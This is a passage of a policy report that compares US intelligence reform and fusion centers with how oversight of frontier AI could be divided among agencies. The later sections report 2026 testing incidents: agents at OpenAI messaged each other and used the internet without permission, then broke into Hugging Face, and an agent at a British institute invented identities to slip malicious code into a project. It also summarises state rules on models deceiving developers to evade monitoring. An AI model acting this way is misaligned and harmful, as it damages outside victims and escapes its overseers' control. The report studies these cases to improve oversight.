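Congress also left the analysis of purely domestic terrorism to the FBI, though the center may receive such intelligence when it needs it for its other duties. Hoffman called the legal bar on acting against domestic terrorism "a dangerous anachronism", because the line between foreign and domestic threats has become less clear. An attacker in Ohio may have learned from a foreign group's videos without contacting the group. But an intelligence center that collects more information about Americans could endanger their privacy. The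 FBI's abusive domestic investigations, which Congress exposed in the 1970s, are a good reason for caution. The committee leaves open whether the present balance is right.

### Too weak, one layer too many, or successful in secret

These facts are consistent with different explanations of the DNI's record. Zelikow's "fifth wheel" warning suggests that the office disappointed because Congress gave it too little authority. Critics such as Richard Posner thought the problem was the added layer itself, which a stronger DNI would presumably have made worse. Defenders can reply that the office has succeeded in ways the public cannot see.

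If the DNI's weak powers were the main problem, the government's files should contain cases of DNIs trying to move money or people and department heads stopping them. A reviewer could start by counting the refused transfers since 2005. But a low count could mean that the departments cooperated or that the DNIs stopped asking because they expected to lose, so the reviewer would also need to look for requests that the DNI's staff prepared and then dropped. The station-chief dispute is one clear public example of a DNI losing, but directors' passive use of their budget powers before 2004 shows that a director can also fail without resistance.

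The 2025 cuts test the claim that the office was an unnecessary layer. If the agencies settle disputes, share reports and remove duplicate programs as well as before with 40 percent fewer people in the office, much of the old staff was probably unnecessary. Longer disputes or duplicate equipment purchases would mean the staff was doing useful work. The effects may take several years to appear, since losing an expert on biological weapons might not matter until there is an outbreak.

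An inspector general with access to secret files could test for hidden success by taking a random sample of plots that the government had stopped. For each plot, the inspector would check whether the NCTC or the DNI's staff had supplied a link that the responsible agency lacked. A plot that the FBI would have stopped anyway should not count. The sample would have to be random because an office choosing its own examples would pick the best ones.

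Without such evidence, a mixed view is the most reasonable. Zelikow concluded in 2012 that the reform had improved the management of the intelligence community, though less than its supporters had hoped, and had largely joined foreign and domestic intelligence. He thought joint analysis had also improved, but more because of how the directors used the law than because of the law itself. The directors' weak powers may even have caused some of the bloat, because an official who cannot give orders needs more staff to negotiate, check and persuade.

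The DNI's experience suggests that a weak coordinator can get agencies to share information and agree on common standards, especially when the president visibly supports the effort. Such an official has a much harder time taking money, people or status from an agency that wants to keep them.

### The powers of the AI task force

Clayton's AI task force has even less formal power than the DNI's office.

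| Power | DNI | AI task force |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | President's announcement and the group's own charter |
| Money | Decides the content of the common intelligence budget and can move limited sums | No announced budget |
| Staff | Has a permanent office, much smaller since 2025 | No announced permanent staff; the leaders have other full-time jobs |
| Agency heads | Must agree to several appointments | No role |
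| Testing of AI models | Can set intelligence priorities for the NSA but does not run the cyber benchmark | Can request studies but does not run the tests |
| Release of AI models | Cannot stop a release | Cannot stop a release |
| Duration | Permanent unless Congress changes the law | Unclear after 120 days |

Becoming chair of the task force did not extend Clayton's powers as DNI to the Commerce Department or CISA, which both take part in the model reviews. He has more influence over the NSA, which runs the classified benchmark under the June executive order, according to SOFX's *Trump signs AI order*. But the order gives that task to the Defense Secretary, acting through the NSA's director, so the Secretary could object under section 1018 if Clayton tried to change how the NSA tests models.

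The task force's other leaders bring powers from their own agencies. Andrew Ferguson's FTC can sue companies, and the June order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, directed Scott Kupor's personnel office to expand a program for hiring cybersecurity specialists. A Chinese news report, *美国人工智能事务主管：负责任开发AI的建议将很快发布* (杨, 2026), describes three committees within the group, led by Ferguson (enforcement and accountability), Kupor (critical infrastructure) and Emil Michael (reporting and response). These officials can do a good deal if they agree, but none can give orders to another's agency.

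The task force does have access to the president, which gives Clayton some of the informal authority that Bush wanted McConnell to have. This may help explain why the AI companies accepted deadlines in December without a legal order. Getting a department to give something up would be a better test of that authority. For instance, Clayton might ask the NSA to show its benchmark results to Commerce staff, or ask Commerce to hold off finishing a review until the NSA had completed its own. If either refused, he would have to persuade the president to intervene, as Blair tried and failed to do.

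Clayton's time is also limited. He has three jobs, as the old Director of Central Intelligence did. He manages the intelligence community, advises the president and leads the AI task force. Only weeks before he was appointed to the task force, the House committee said that managing the community should be the DNI's primary mission.

It is unclear what will happen when the 120 days end on February 12, 2027. The Deccan Chronicle says the task force has this period to write its report, whereas the Chinese account calls it the group's formal period of operation. In October, Clayton said recommendations would come out gradually but declined to promise a date.

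If the task force closed, the NSA, the Treasury and Commerce would keep their present roles. The working group that follows up on the companies' promises would need a new host, but Michael could continue to run the incident-reporting system from the Pentagon. The task force could instead become permanent as the NCTC did, first by executive order and then by law. Trump could sign an order giving it defined duties and staff on loan from the agencies, but only Congress could give it its own budget and powers that a later president could not simply withdraw.

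## What fusion centers show about many local reporting points

The AI task force's incident-reporting system will depend on what companies send and what officials do with it, whatever happens to the task force in February. The federal government had a similar problem after 2001, when it wanted local police across the country to report signs of terrorism. Much of that information went through state and local fusion centers. In 2012, Senate investigators found that the centers' reports to Washington were often late or irrelevant, and that some endangered civil liberties.

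### How a local report reaches Washington

States and cities own and run the centers. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, counts 80 of them. Their staff come from federal, state and local law enforcement, fire and emergency services, and a few private companies. One of the largest, in Norwalk, California, had more than 80 full-time staff in 2012 and combined information from 166 police departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized*.

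The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provides fusion centers with staff, training, security clearances, access to federal computer systems, and grants. The Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services have also contributed money, according to federal grant terms published by the City of Santa Ana, California.

Suppose a police officer near Los Angeles stops a car and sees extremist literature on the back seat. The officer's department reports this to the Norwalk center, where analysts compare the report with other records. If a DHS intelligence officer stationed there thinks federal agencies should know, that officer drafts a "homeland intelligence report" and sends it to DHS's intelligence office in Washington. Reviewers check whether the draft is useful and whether DHS may lawfully keep and share it. If they approve it, the office distributes it to other intelligence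 agencies.

The same observation can reach the federal government in other ways. A national program lets fusion centers and the FBI exchange suspicious activity reports directly, and a police officer on loan to an FBI task force can pass the observation to the FBI. The Santa Ana grant terms list drug-trafficking task forces, police intelligence units and real-time crime centers among the bodies that share information with the fusion centers.

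### Thirteen months of reports

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent two years examining the centers. Its October 2012 report, *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*, covers the drafts that DHS staff at the centers filed from April 1, 2009 to April 30, 2010.

The department canceled 188 of the 610 drafts, or 31 percent, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. It published 386 unclassified reports, and only 94 of these had any connection to terrorism. Many of the others concerned the smuggling of drugs, cash or people.

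Even the 94 reports were of doubtful value. The department published most of them months after receiving them. More than a quarter appeared to duplicate information that the FBI was already sharing through a faster process, and one repeated a Justice Department press release from months earlier. The subcommittee "could identify nothing that uncovered a terrorist threat" in the reports it reviewed, and it found no case in which a center had helped disrupt an active plot.

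The subcommittee also checked successes that officials had credited to the centers. In 2009 Najibullah Zazi traveled from Colorado to New York, planning to blow himself up on the subway. Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano later said that a fusion center near Denver had played the key role in combining information from the public with evidence gathered after his arrest. The subcommittee found that the center itself had checked a few public databases and answered questions from the press. Colorado state troopers assigned to the center made a crucial contribution, but they were also assigned to help the FBI and would have done the same work without the center.

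The right test is to ask what would have happened without the center, but it is hard to apply fairly. Troopers who already worked with the FBI would probably have helped anyway, but contacts made at a center might help another investigation without appearing in any record.

A center could also raise a false alarm. In 2011 the Illinois center reported that a hacker in Russia had used stolen passwords to break into a local water district's control system. The supposed hacker worked for the utility and had logged in legitimately while on a family vacation there. The center could probably have caught the mistake by calling the account's owner before publishing the report.

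### What the spending estimate shows

DHS could not tell the subcommittee how much federal money had gone to the centers. Its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion.

The uncertainty about spending came from how the department funded fusion centers. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, gave grants to the states, and each state decided how much to spend on its centers. *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, written by Dansky (2012) for the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that states received more than $780 million through this program in fiscal year 2012. The department did not know what share went to the centers.

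Without that figure, officials could not tell whether a center was worth its cost, or even whether one center spent $2 million to produce ten useful reports in a year while another spent $10 million. The department would also have had trouble noticing waste or theft, though the range does not prove that either occurred. The subcommittee recommended that the department track the money going to each center and link funding to performance. GAO found in November 2014 that the department had begun assessing the centers' capabilities and results but still needed to account for federal funding more accurately.

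Responsibility was divided here too. The states chose how to spend the grants, FEMA administered them, and the department's intelligence office received the reports. Each had part of the information needed to judge a center.

### Reports on lawful activity

Some drafts described activities that the Constitution protects. One examined a Muslim community group's reading list, "Ten Book Recommendations for Every Muslim", because four of the books were by people listed in a federal counterterrorism database. A DHS reviewer said the department could not report on writings just because of who wrote them, and the department did not publish the draft. Other reports discussed American citizens speaking at mosques or talking to Muslim groups about parenting, according to Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers*.

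The department had introduced a longer privacy and civil liberties review in 2009. The review stopped most of the troubling drafts from leaving the department, but it delayed other reports by months. The department also kept copies of canceled drafts, possibly in violation of the Privacy Act.

The review covered only what centers sent to Washington. Dansky points out that nobody could tell how many similar reports the centers had distributed locally. A false report about a person could lead local police to search that person illegally, even if no federal official saw it. She also criticizes the two hours of privacy and civil liberties training that some center staff received, and argues that training and technical advice cannot replace oversight.

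The Brennan Center has since accused the centers of continuing to produce flawed analysis, monitoring people engaged in protected activities and leaking sensitive law enforcement information. In 2020 hackers stole internal files from a company that hosted websites for many centers and police departments, and activists published the files. Adding reporting points therefore creates a security risk as well as a privacy risk, particularly if many use the same contractor.

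### Replies to the Senate study

The Senate homeland security committee, to which the subcommittee belongs, defended the centers in a statement quoted by Dansky, saying they had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases". She replies that the committee ignored several of the study's main findings, including that spending on the centers was unknown and that some of their reports violated people's rights.

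DHS called the investigation "fundamentally flawed" and its report out of date, inaccurate and misleading. The newest drafts in the sample were about two and a half years old by then, so the centers could have improved in the meantime. The department also objected that investigators had seen some intelligence with classified details removed, which made its value harder to judge. That could explain why some reports looked empty, but it would not explain why so many were late or why the department itself canceled almost a third of the drafts.

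The department's stronger objection was that the study focused on information the centers produced and ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. If a sheriff learns from a fusion center that a fugitive may be in the county, that benefit does not appear in any of the 610 drafts. Michael Downing, who led the Los Angeles police department's counterterrorism bureau, said the police had gotten "a lot of value" from closer cooperation. He described the information as mostly "white noise" with "occasionally gold nuggets".

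Downing said the Norwalk center had helped start terrorism investigations in the previous year, including one that began with literature found during a traffic stop and another about a man who tried to recruit young Muslims to kill. He did not know whether any of the cases had led to a conviction. Conviction is a demanding standard, since an investigation can be worthwhile even if it clears the suspect. But without some record of the outcomes, nobody can say how many of the leads were valuable.

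Later assessments have been mixed. After visiting about 30 centers, the Republican staff of the House Homeland Security Committee concluded in 2013 that the network was an important asset but that its centers did not work together as well as they should. At a House subcommittee discussion in 2023, members of both parties supported more money for the centers. Seth Magaziner, the panel's senior Democrat, wanted to build on "the strength of the fusion center model" against foreign and domestic threats, according to Route Fifty's *Lawmakers advocate more funds for state fusion centers* (2023). Their support doesn't show that the centers detect plots.

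GAO has been more critical of the wider system. It removed terrorism information sharing from its High Risk List in 2017, but the full title of its *Counterterrorism* (2023) still called for action to develop the information sharing environment. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2025) found that the DHS intelligence office, which receives the centers' reports, had not consistently completed some of its oversight of the department's intelligence work. For example, the office did not finish a budget for that work until 2024. Neither report repeats the Senate's review of individual drafts, so finding out whether the drafts have improved since 2010 would require examining a more recent sample.

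### Why the reports were poor

The poor reports have at least three possible explanations. There may have been too many centers, their staff may not have agreed on what to report, or the staff may not have learned which reports were useful. Each problem would need a different remedy.

The number of drafts coming from the centers should not by itself have caused delays of months, even with several reviewers checking each draft. The sample contains about 47 drafts a month from more than 70 centers, so an average center filed about two every three months, and Washington received roughly two per working day. The DHS intelligence office may have had too few qualified reviewers, but that would be a staffing problem at DHS rather than a result of having many centers.

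Having many reporting points helps explain the duplication. The FBI and a fusion center could each send the same information to Washington, and the later report added nothing unless it contained a new detail. More reporting points also produce more false alarms, just as adding independent evaluators does, and make it harder to watch for civil liberties violations. Closing half the centers might reduce these problems, but the remaining centers could still send irrelevant reports.

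The evidence for the second explanation is stronger. Most of the published reports were not about terrorism, although the federal government had promoted the centers mainly as a way to share counterterrorism information. According to the Brennan Center, fusion centers quickly expanded their missions to cover any crime or hazard. A report on a drug courier could therefore be good work by a state police analyst but useless to a federal analyst looking for terrorists. The DHS officers who drafted the reports needed to know which readers they were writing for, yet the department required only a week of training before sending them to the centers.

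The post-2001 reforms may have encouraged staff to share too much information. The 9/11 Commission had criticized the agencies' "need-to-know" culture and wanted one based on the "need to share". In *Devastating Senate Committee Report on Fusion Centers*, Waxman (2012), a Columbia law professor, argues that earlier failures to share information sometimes put pressure on officials to pass on too much. He thinks the government may also have focused too much on collecting and sharing information and too little on separating good information from bad. A standard for what to leave out would have helped with both problems.

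There is also some evidence that feedback was poor. The Senate subcommittee found that officials who repeatedly wrote useless or possibly illegal reports faced no sanction. The reviewer who rejected the reading-list draft gave a clear reason, and sending it to every center might have kept others from making the same mistake.

In December 2010, GAO found that the DHS intelligence office was trying to learn what state and local agencies needed and what they thought of its reports, but could strengthen these efforts, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Fusion Centers in Government Accountability Office Reports*. When police departments tell federal officials which warnings they can use, they may also learn what those officials want reported.

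The department could compare these remedies in a six-month trial. It could give one group of centers a short standard with examples of good and bad reports, give a second group a written explanation for every rejected draft, and change nothing for a third. At the rate of 2009 and 2010, each group would file about 94 drafts. That would probably be enough to detect a drop in the share of canceled drafts from 31 percent to 15, but not a small improvement. The department would also have to check that centers were not filing fewer reports to avoid rejection.

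### What California and New York require from AI companies

State AI laws have created new places to report a dangerous model. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, covering developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York enacted the RAISE Act that December and amended it in 2026 to follow California's law more closely.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
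|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the developer discovers the incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

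If a developer discovered and confirmed an incident on March 1, 2027, it would have to tell New York by March 4 but could wait until March 16 to tell California. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California would also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California calls the events that a developer must report "critical safety incidents", and there are four kinds:

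- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

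A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

Many of the incidents that worried federal officials in 2026 could fall outside this definition. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the harm was to computer systems. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if it injured someone, caused enormous damage, or involved the agents deceiving the company in the way the fourth category describes. The task force's first case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, would be even less likely to qualify. California's threshold is so high that the state could receive too few reports, unlike Washington, which received many it did not need from the fusion centers.

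The deadline also runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so even a 24-hour deadline would not have started running while OpenAI was unaware of its agents' attack.

California also requires information before anything goes wrong. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries could cover models a company never releases, which no federal agency has a duty to examine. But the assessments are the company's own, and the office does not test the models.

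### Whether the reports reach federal testers

California's law allows but does not require the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the federal government. The office must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. CAISI and the NSA have the expertise to investigate a dangerous model, but the law does not entitle them to see a report about one.

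From January 2027, the office must also publish an anonymized, aggregated summary of the incidents each year. The summary could show whether a type of incident is becoming more common. But it would do little to help a federal evaluator who needed to know which model had failed, and it could appear many months after the incident.

Federal and state reporting could become one system. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of a separate state report, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. Emil Michael's reporting system might eventually meet that condition. A company could then report once, but California would depend on the federal government to pass on anything the state needed to know.

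The federal government could also try to remove the state requirements. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges, whereas Congress could override the states directly. If the courts or Congress removed the state requirements before a federal reporting duty was in place, companies would have fewer legal obligations to report incidents.

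### Few companies and many recipients

The comparison with fusion centers has limits. Hundreds of thousands of local police officers might notice something suspicious, and the centers were supposed to turn their observations into a few useful reports. Only a few companies make frontier models, but an incident at one of them could soon be reported to California, New York, Michael's system and any federal agency already reviewing the model.

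Police and AI companies also have different incentives to report. After 2001, a police officer who ignored a future terrorist had reason to fear blame, but had little to lose by filing an unnecessary report. An AI company that reports an incident may face lawsuits, bad publicity or a delay to its next model. Under a vague standard, police would therefore tend to report too much and companies too little. A company's engineers also usually know much more about a model than the officials who receive the report, so the officials may not notice what the report leaves out.

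Having several recipients could help if they ask different questions. New York's office might notice that a company's account changed between its first report and the one it later sent to California. But if all the recipients get the same text, they only have several copies of one company's account. An official in Washington could mistake three reports of the same incident for three separate warnings, which a shared incident number would prevent. Each recipient could also assume that another was checking the facts, so they would need to agree on who follows up.

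The fusion centers' experience applies most directly to reports from outside the companies. California's law requires the Office of Emergency Services to let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The office must review reports from developers, but it may choose whether to review those from the public. Many people may report an ordinary software error or an offensive answer, and a few may have noticed something the developer has not, as Hugging Face did in 2026. If the office had a backlog like the one in Washington in 2009, a report from the next such victim could wait for months.

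## How AI oversight duties could be divided

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents are the best evidence so far on how to divide AI oversight, because some of the companies published dates showing who knew what and when. According to the public accounts, no US agency discovered any of the break-ins.

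### Who knew about the 2026 testing incidents

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs almost two months before the company understood what its agents had done. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a test but let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 5 the company opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling it did not realize the agents were communicating. Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later.

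Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes how the company detected the intrusion itself. It had also notified law enforcement, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI's investigators to the connection on July 20. They told Hugging Face that day, and the company told the public on July 21.

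For several days, law enforcement had the victim's report while OpenAI had the records of its agents. The CIA and the FBI had also held different information about the September 11 hijackers, but in 2026 some of the information was outside the government.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three break-ins that staff found within a day of starting. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. The review missed a fourth break-in, which Anthropic (2026) reported in September.

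During model testing at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent invented identities to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused the code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ended all the test runs within an hour of an alert, but the alert came three days after the activity began. It came from general security monitoring that was not designed to watch the test.

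| Tester | Activity began | Its staff recognized it | Others learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | July 11 | July 20 | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 |
| Anthropic, three break-ins | April | July 24 | The contractor and affected organizations from July 27, the public on July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | The public in September |
| AI Security Institute, attempted attacks | July 25 | July 28 | GitHub, which hosted the project, before the institute published its report |

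All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in test environments built by Irregular, a security-testing company. Irregular also ran the environments in Meta's case and in a separate OpenAI incident, which EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026) warns against confusing with the Hugging Face attack. It also ran the tests in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May (Willison, 2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Anthropic and Meta cases to configuration errors that gave the models internet access. Irregular said the attacks were not sophisticated and that no problems remained unresolved, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Even so, four competing companies had relied on one contractor, creating the risk of a common-mode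 failure in testing, where one mistake could expose them all.

### How many bodies each duty needs

Overseeing frontier AI involves at least six duties: receiving reports, testing models, combining information, deciding what to do, acting, and checking the people who decide. A government does not have to divide them all in the same way.

Reports should be able to reach the government by several routes, because the first person to notice a problem may be a victim, an employee or a contractor. The evidence for this is moderate. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI understood it, but more routes also bring duplicate and irrelevant reports, as happened with the fusion centers. Relying on one office would be risky if its definition of a reportable incident were too narrow. At a hearing on August 10, a California emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report,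 according to Mission Local (2026).

Adding offices would not help if they all used California's definition of a reportable incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that New York and Illinois use the same definition. Arnold and Llerena object that without a report, officials may be unable to tell whether an incident met the law's test of deception and greater catastrophic risk. They would have companies report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, sending a short notice first if a full report would slow the response. They also warn that a report does little good inside a state agency with limited authority. However many agencies receive reports, there is a strong case for one shared log that every responsible agency can see.

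Several bodies should also test models, provided they use different methods. The evidence is again moderate. Independent testers will clearly miss less together than one would alone, but the best direct example is a single case, the American and British testing of ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The Irregular cases show the danger of depending on one tester. The British incident shows a risk of adding more, because each tester runs powerful models with some safeguards turned off. In 10 of the British institute's 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Experts are also scarce, and two well-staffed testers with different skills would probably catch more than four weak ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government-run assessment could be faster than building a private industry of assessors.

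One body should have the duty to combine information from different sources. The evidence for this is strong, since several agencies held parts of the Mihdhar and Hazmi case and nobody was responsible for combining them. In the Irregular cases, Anthropic told Irregular about its break-ins on July 27. If such a body had heard the same day, it could have asked Irregular's other customers to search their records at once. Instead, OpenAI reported its case on August 4, Meta on August 5 and Google in September. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025) records that these companies had already agreed to share information about threats through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Yet Anthropic began its review because of a public announcement.

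If several agencies shared the duty to combine information, each might expect another to contact the companies. But a single body could misread the evidence, and even two groups of analysts missed the Detroit plot. The testers should therefore be able to see and challenge the body's conclusions.

The case for a single owner is strongest when someone must decide what to do next in a particular incident. At Fort Hood, two FBI offices each left that decision to the other. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026. One team saw the agents in May and on-call staff saw them in June, but the leaders in July did not understand what either group had seen, even though they all worked for one company. OpenAI now plans to specify which signs staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test, warn outsiders or approve a restart. The FBI offices lacked such rules. Neither case shows that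 the same official should own every incident, and an owner who wrongly decides to wait can hold up everyone else.

Responsibility for action is harder to concentrate in one office because agencies such as CISA and the FTC have different legal powers. A lead official who tried to do all the work directly would need skills and powers that other agencies already have. Moderate evidence supports having the lead official assign tasks and the agencies carry them out, as the 9/11 Commission proposed. The DNI's experience suggests that this works only if agencies cannot easily refuse.

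It would also cause trouble if several agencies restricted models without a common rule. In August five Democratic senators criticized the administration's oversight of frontier models as unpredictable and its standards as opaque, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). They sent their letter to leaders in the White House, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the State, Treasury and Commerce Departments, CyberScoop reported. The letter mentions a period when Anthropic was under export controls. Those controls may have been the legal basis for suspending its model, and they would explain why the senators wrote to so many offices.

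The officials who decide need more than one independent check, though probably not dozens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered frontier models and applies it, so no outside expert can catch its errors. The federation proposes using federally funded research centers, which do not depend on the developers for money. Several of these centers work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers. An inspector general or an office that answers to Congress would also be useful.

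Congress also shows how having too many checks can go wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, a Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management opened an investigation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Other senators and House members sent their own letters. Representative Casar's office noted in its second letter to OpenAI that the company had answered earlier questions by pointing to a conference presentation, a blog post and published reports. A single committee with the power to demand documents might have learned more than lawmakers did by writing separately.

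### Testing the idea of several detectors and one decider

One way to combine these findings is to have several bodies look for problems and make one named official responsible for following up. The weekly council that Jen Easterly proposed in the Oman Observer comes close, although its members would share their information in one room.

Suppose a model under test breaks into a hospital's computers on day 0. The hospital reports the intrusion on day 3 without knowing who was responsible. On day 4 the developer reports an unplanned internet connection in one of its tests, which it considers a minor fault. An overseer has to connect the two reports and get the test stopped.

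The times for each step are assumptions:

- An agency takes two days to read a report, then two more to compare it with others and check the developer's records.
- A decision takes one day, and the developer takes another day to stop the test.
- Testers need one day to pass their findings to a lead official, who takes two extra days if the findings conflict.
- Three equal agencies take five days to agree on which of them will act, or ten if one disagrees.
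- A monthly review on day 30 reopens any case that officials have set aside.

With one agency, staff finish reading both reports on day 6 and comparing them on day 8. The agency head decides on day 9, and the test stops on day 10. Where there are three agencies, each receives both reports. The table shows when the test would stop in each case.

| What happens | One agency | Three equal agencies | Three testers and a lead official |
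|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | Day 10 | Day 15 | Day 11 |
| One reader dismisses the developer's report | Day 34 | Day 20 | Day 13 |
| The official who decides is wrong to wait | Day 32 | Day 16 if another agency steps in, otherwise day 32 | Day 32 |
| The developer reports on day 20 | Day 26 | Day 31 | Day 27 |

Adding testers under a lead official takes one day longer when everything goes well but saves 21 days when a reader makes a mistake. The saving depends on the testers reading the reports separately. If two of them accepted the first one's judgment, the test would run until day 35, a day longer than with a single agency.

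Appointing a lead official also does not prevent that official from wrongly deciding to wait. The arrangement needs a way around the official, such as letting any tester take a disagreement to a named superior who must answer within three days. With that appeal, the test would stop on day 14. A single agency could allow appeals too, but if its first reading were careless, nobody would know there was anything to appeal.

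The equal agencies do better than estimated if they already know and trust each other. If they could agree in one day on who should act, as they might during a public alarm like that of December 1999, they would be as fast as the lead official.

The developer's late report matters more than most of these differences. It adds 16 days under every arrangement, while the fastest and slowest arrangements differ by only five days when everything goes well. In actual incidents, OpenAI took nine days to recognize that its agents had entered Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three cases. Requiring companies to monitor their tests and report surprises quickly would probably save more time than any rearrangement of agencies.

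### How existing proposals divide the work

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published five weeks before the Hugging Face attack, would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. The most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model without a completed evaluation and face no penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time.

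OpenAI's plan provides for several testers but leaves the final decision about each release with the developer. CAISI would certify outside assessors, who would periodically examine, among other things, powerful models that companies use internally. But the duty to report incidents would cover deployed models, and the model that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face was for internal research only. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks, removing other places to report incidents.

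In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's accompanying framework, which called for binding audits. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further, proposing outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

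Evaluators inside OpenAI might have heard about the agents in May, when an agency waiting for a formal report could not have. But they might also come to see problems the way the company's staff do, so they should report to someone outside the company.

The bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published in October, was weaker than Amodei's November plan. Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met that standard. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Court review is a useful check on officials who act too readily, but it does not help when they fail to act.

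The European Union's AI Act separates oversight of models from oversight of their uses. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with them. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Each model therefore has one clear overseer, while many national authorities watch for problems in how it is used.

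The weak point is the connection between national authorities and the AI Office. If a hospital system in Spain and a bank's system in Poland fail because of the same model, two national authorities may each treat the failure as a local problem. Someone has to notice the common cause and tell the AI Office. The division among federal agencies that Scott Kupor suggested to Curi would have the same problem without an equivalent of the AI Office.

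| Proposal or law | Who tests frontier models | Who can stop one |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, plus outside assessors it certifies | The developer |
| Anthropic's October bill | Evaluators who need no license | The government, if it convinces a court |
| Amodei's November plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies | The government, which could also block risky training |
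| EU AI Act | Developers; the AI Office can also run evaluations | The European Commission |

Another bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors and create a position to oversee AI security, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, from Lieu's office. The position could fill the gap that OpenAI's blueprint leaves if its holder had to follow each incident to the end. Without that duty, it would be closer to the weak coordinating offices that the intelligence reform produced.

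### Where the comparison with intelligence breaks down

The intelligence agencies were looking for unknown people among millions, whereas an AI overseer can list the companies that make frontier models and telephone each one or place an evaluator there. But the overseer cannot know in advance who the victims will be, or identify every contractor who might leave a test open to the internet. The lesson about giving outsiders a way to report therefore still applies, and somebody still needs to compare their reports.

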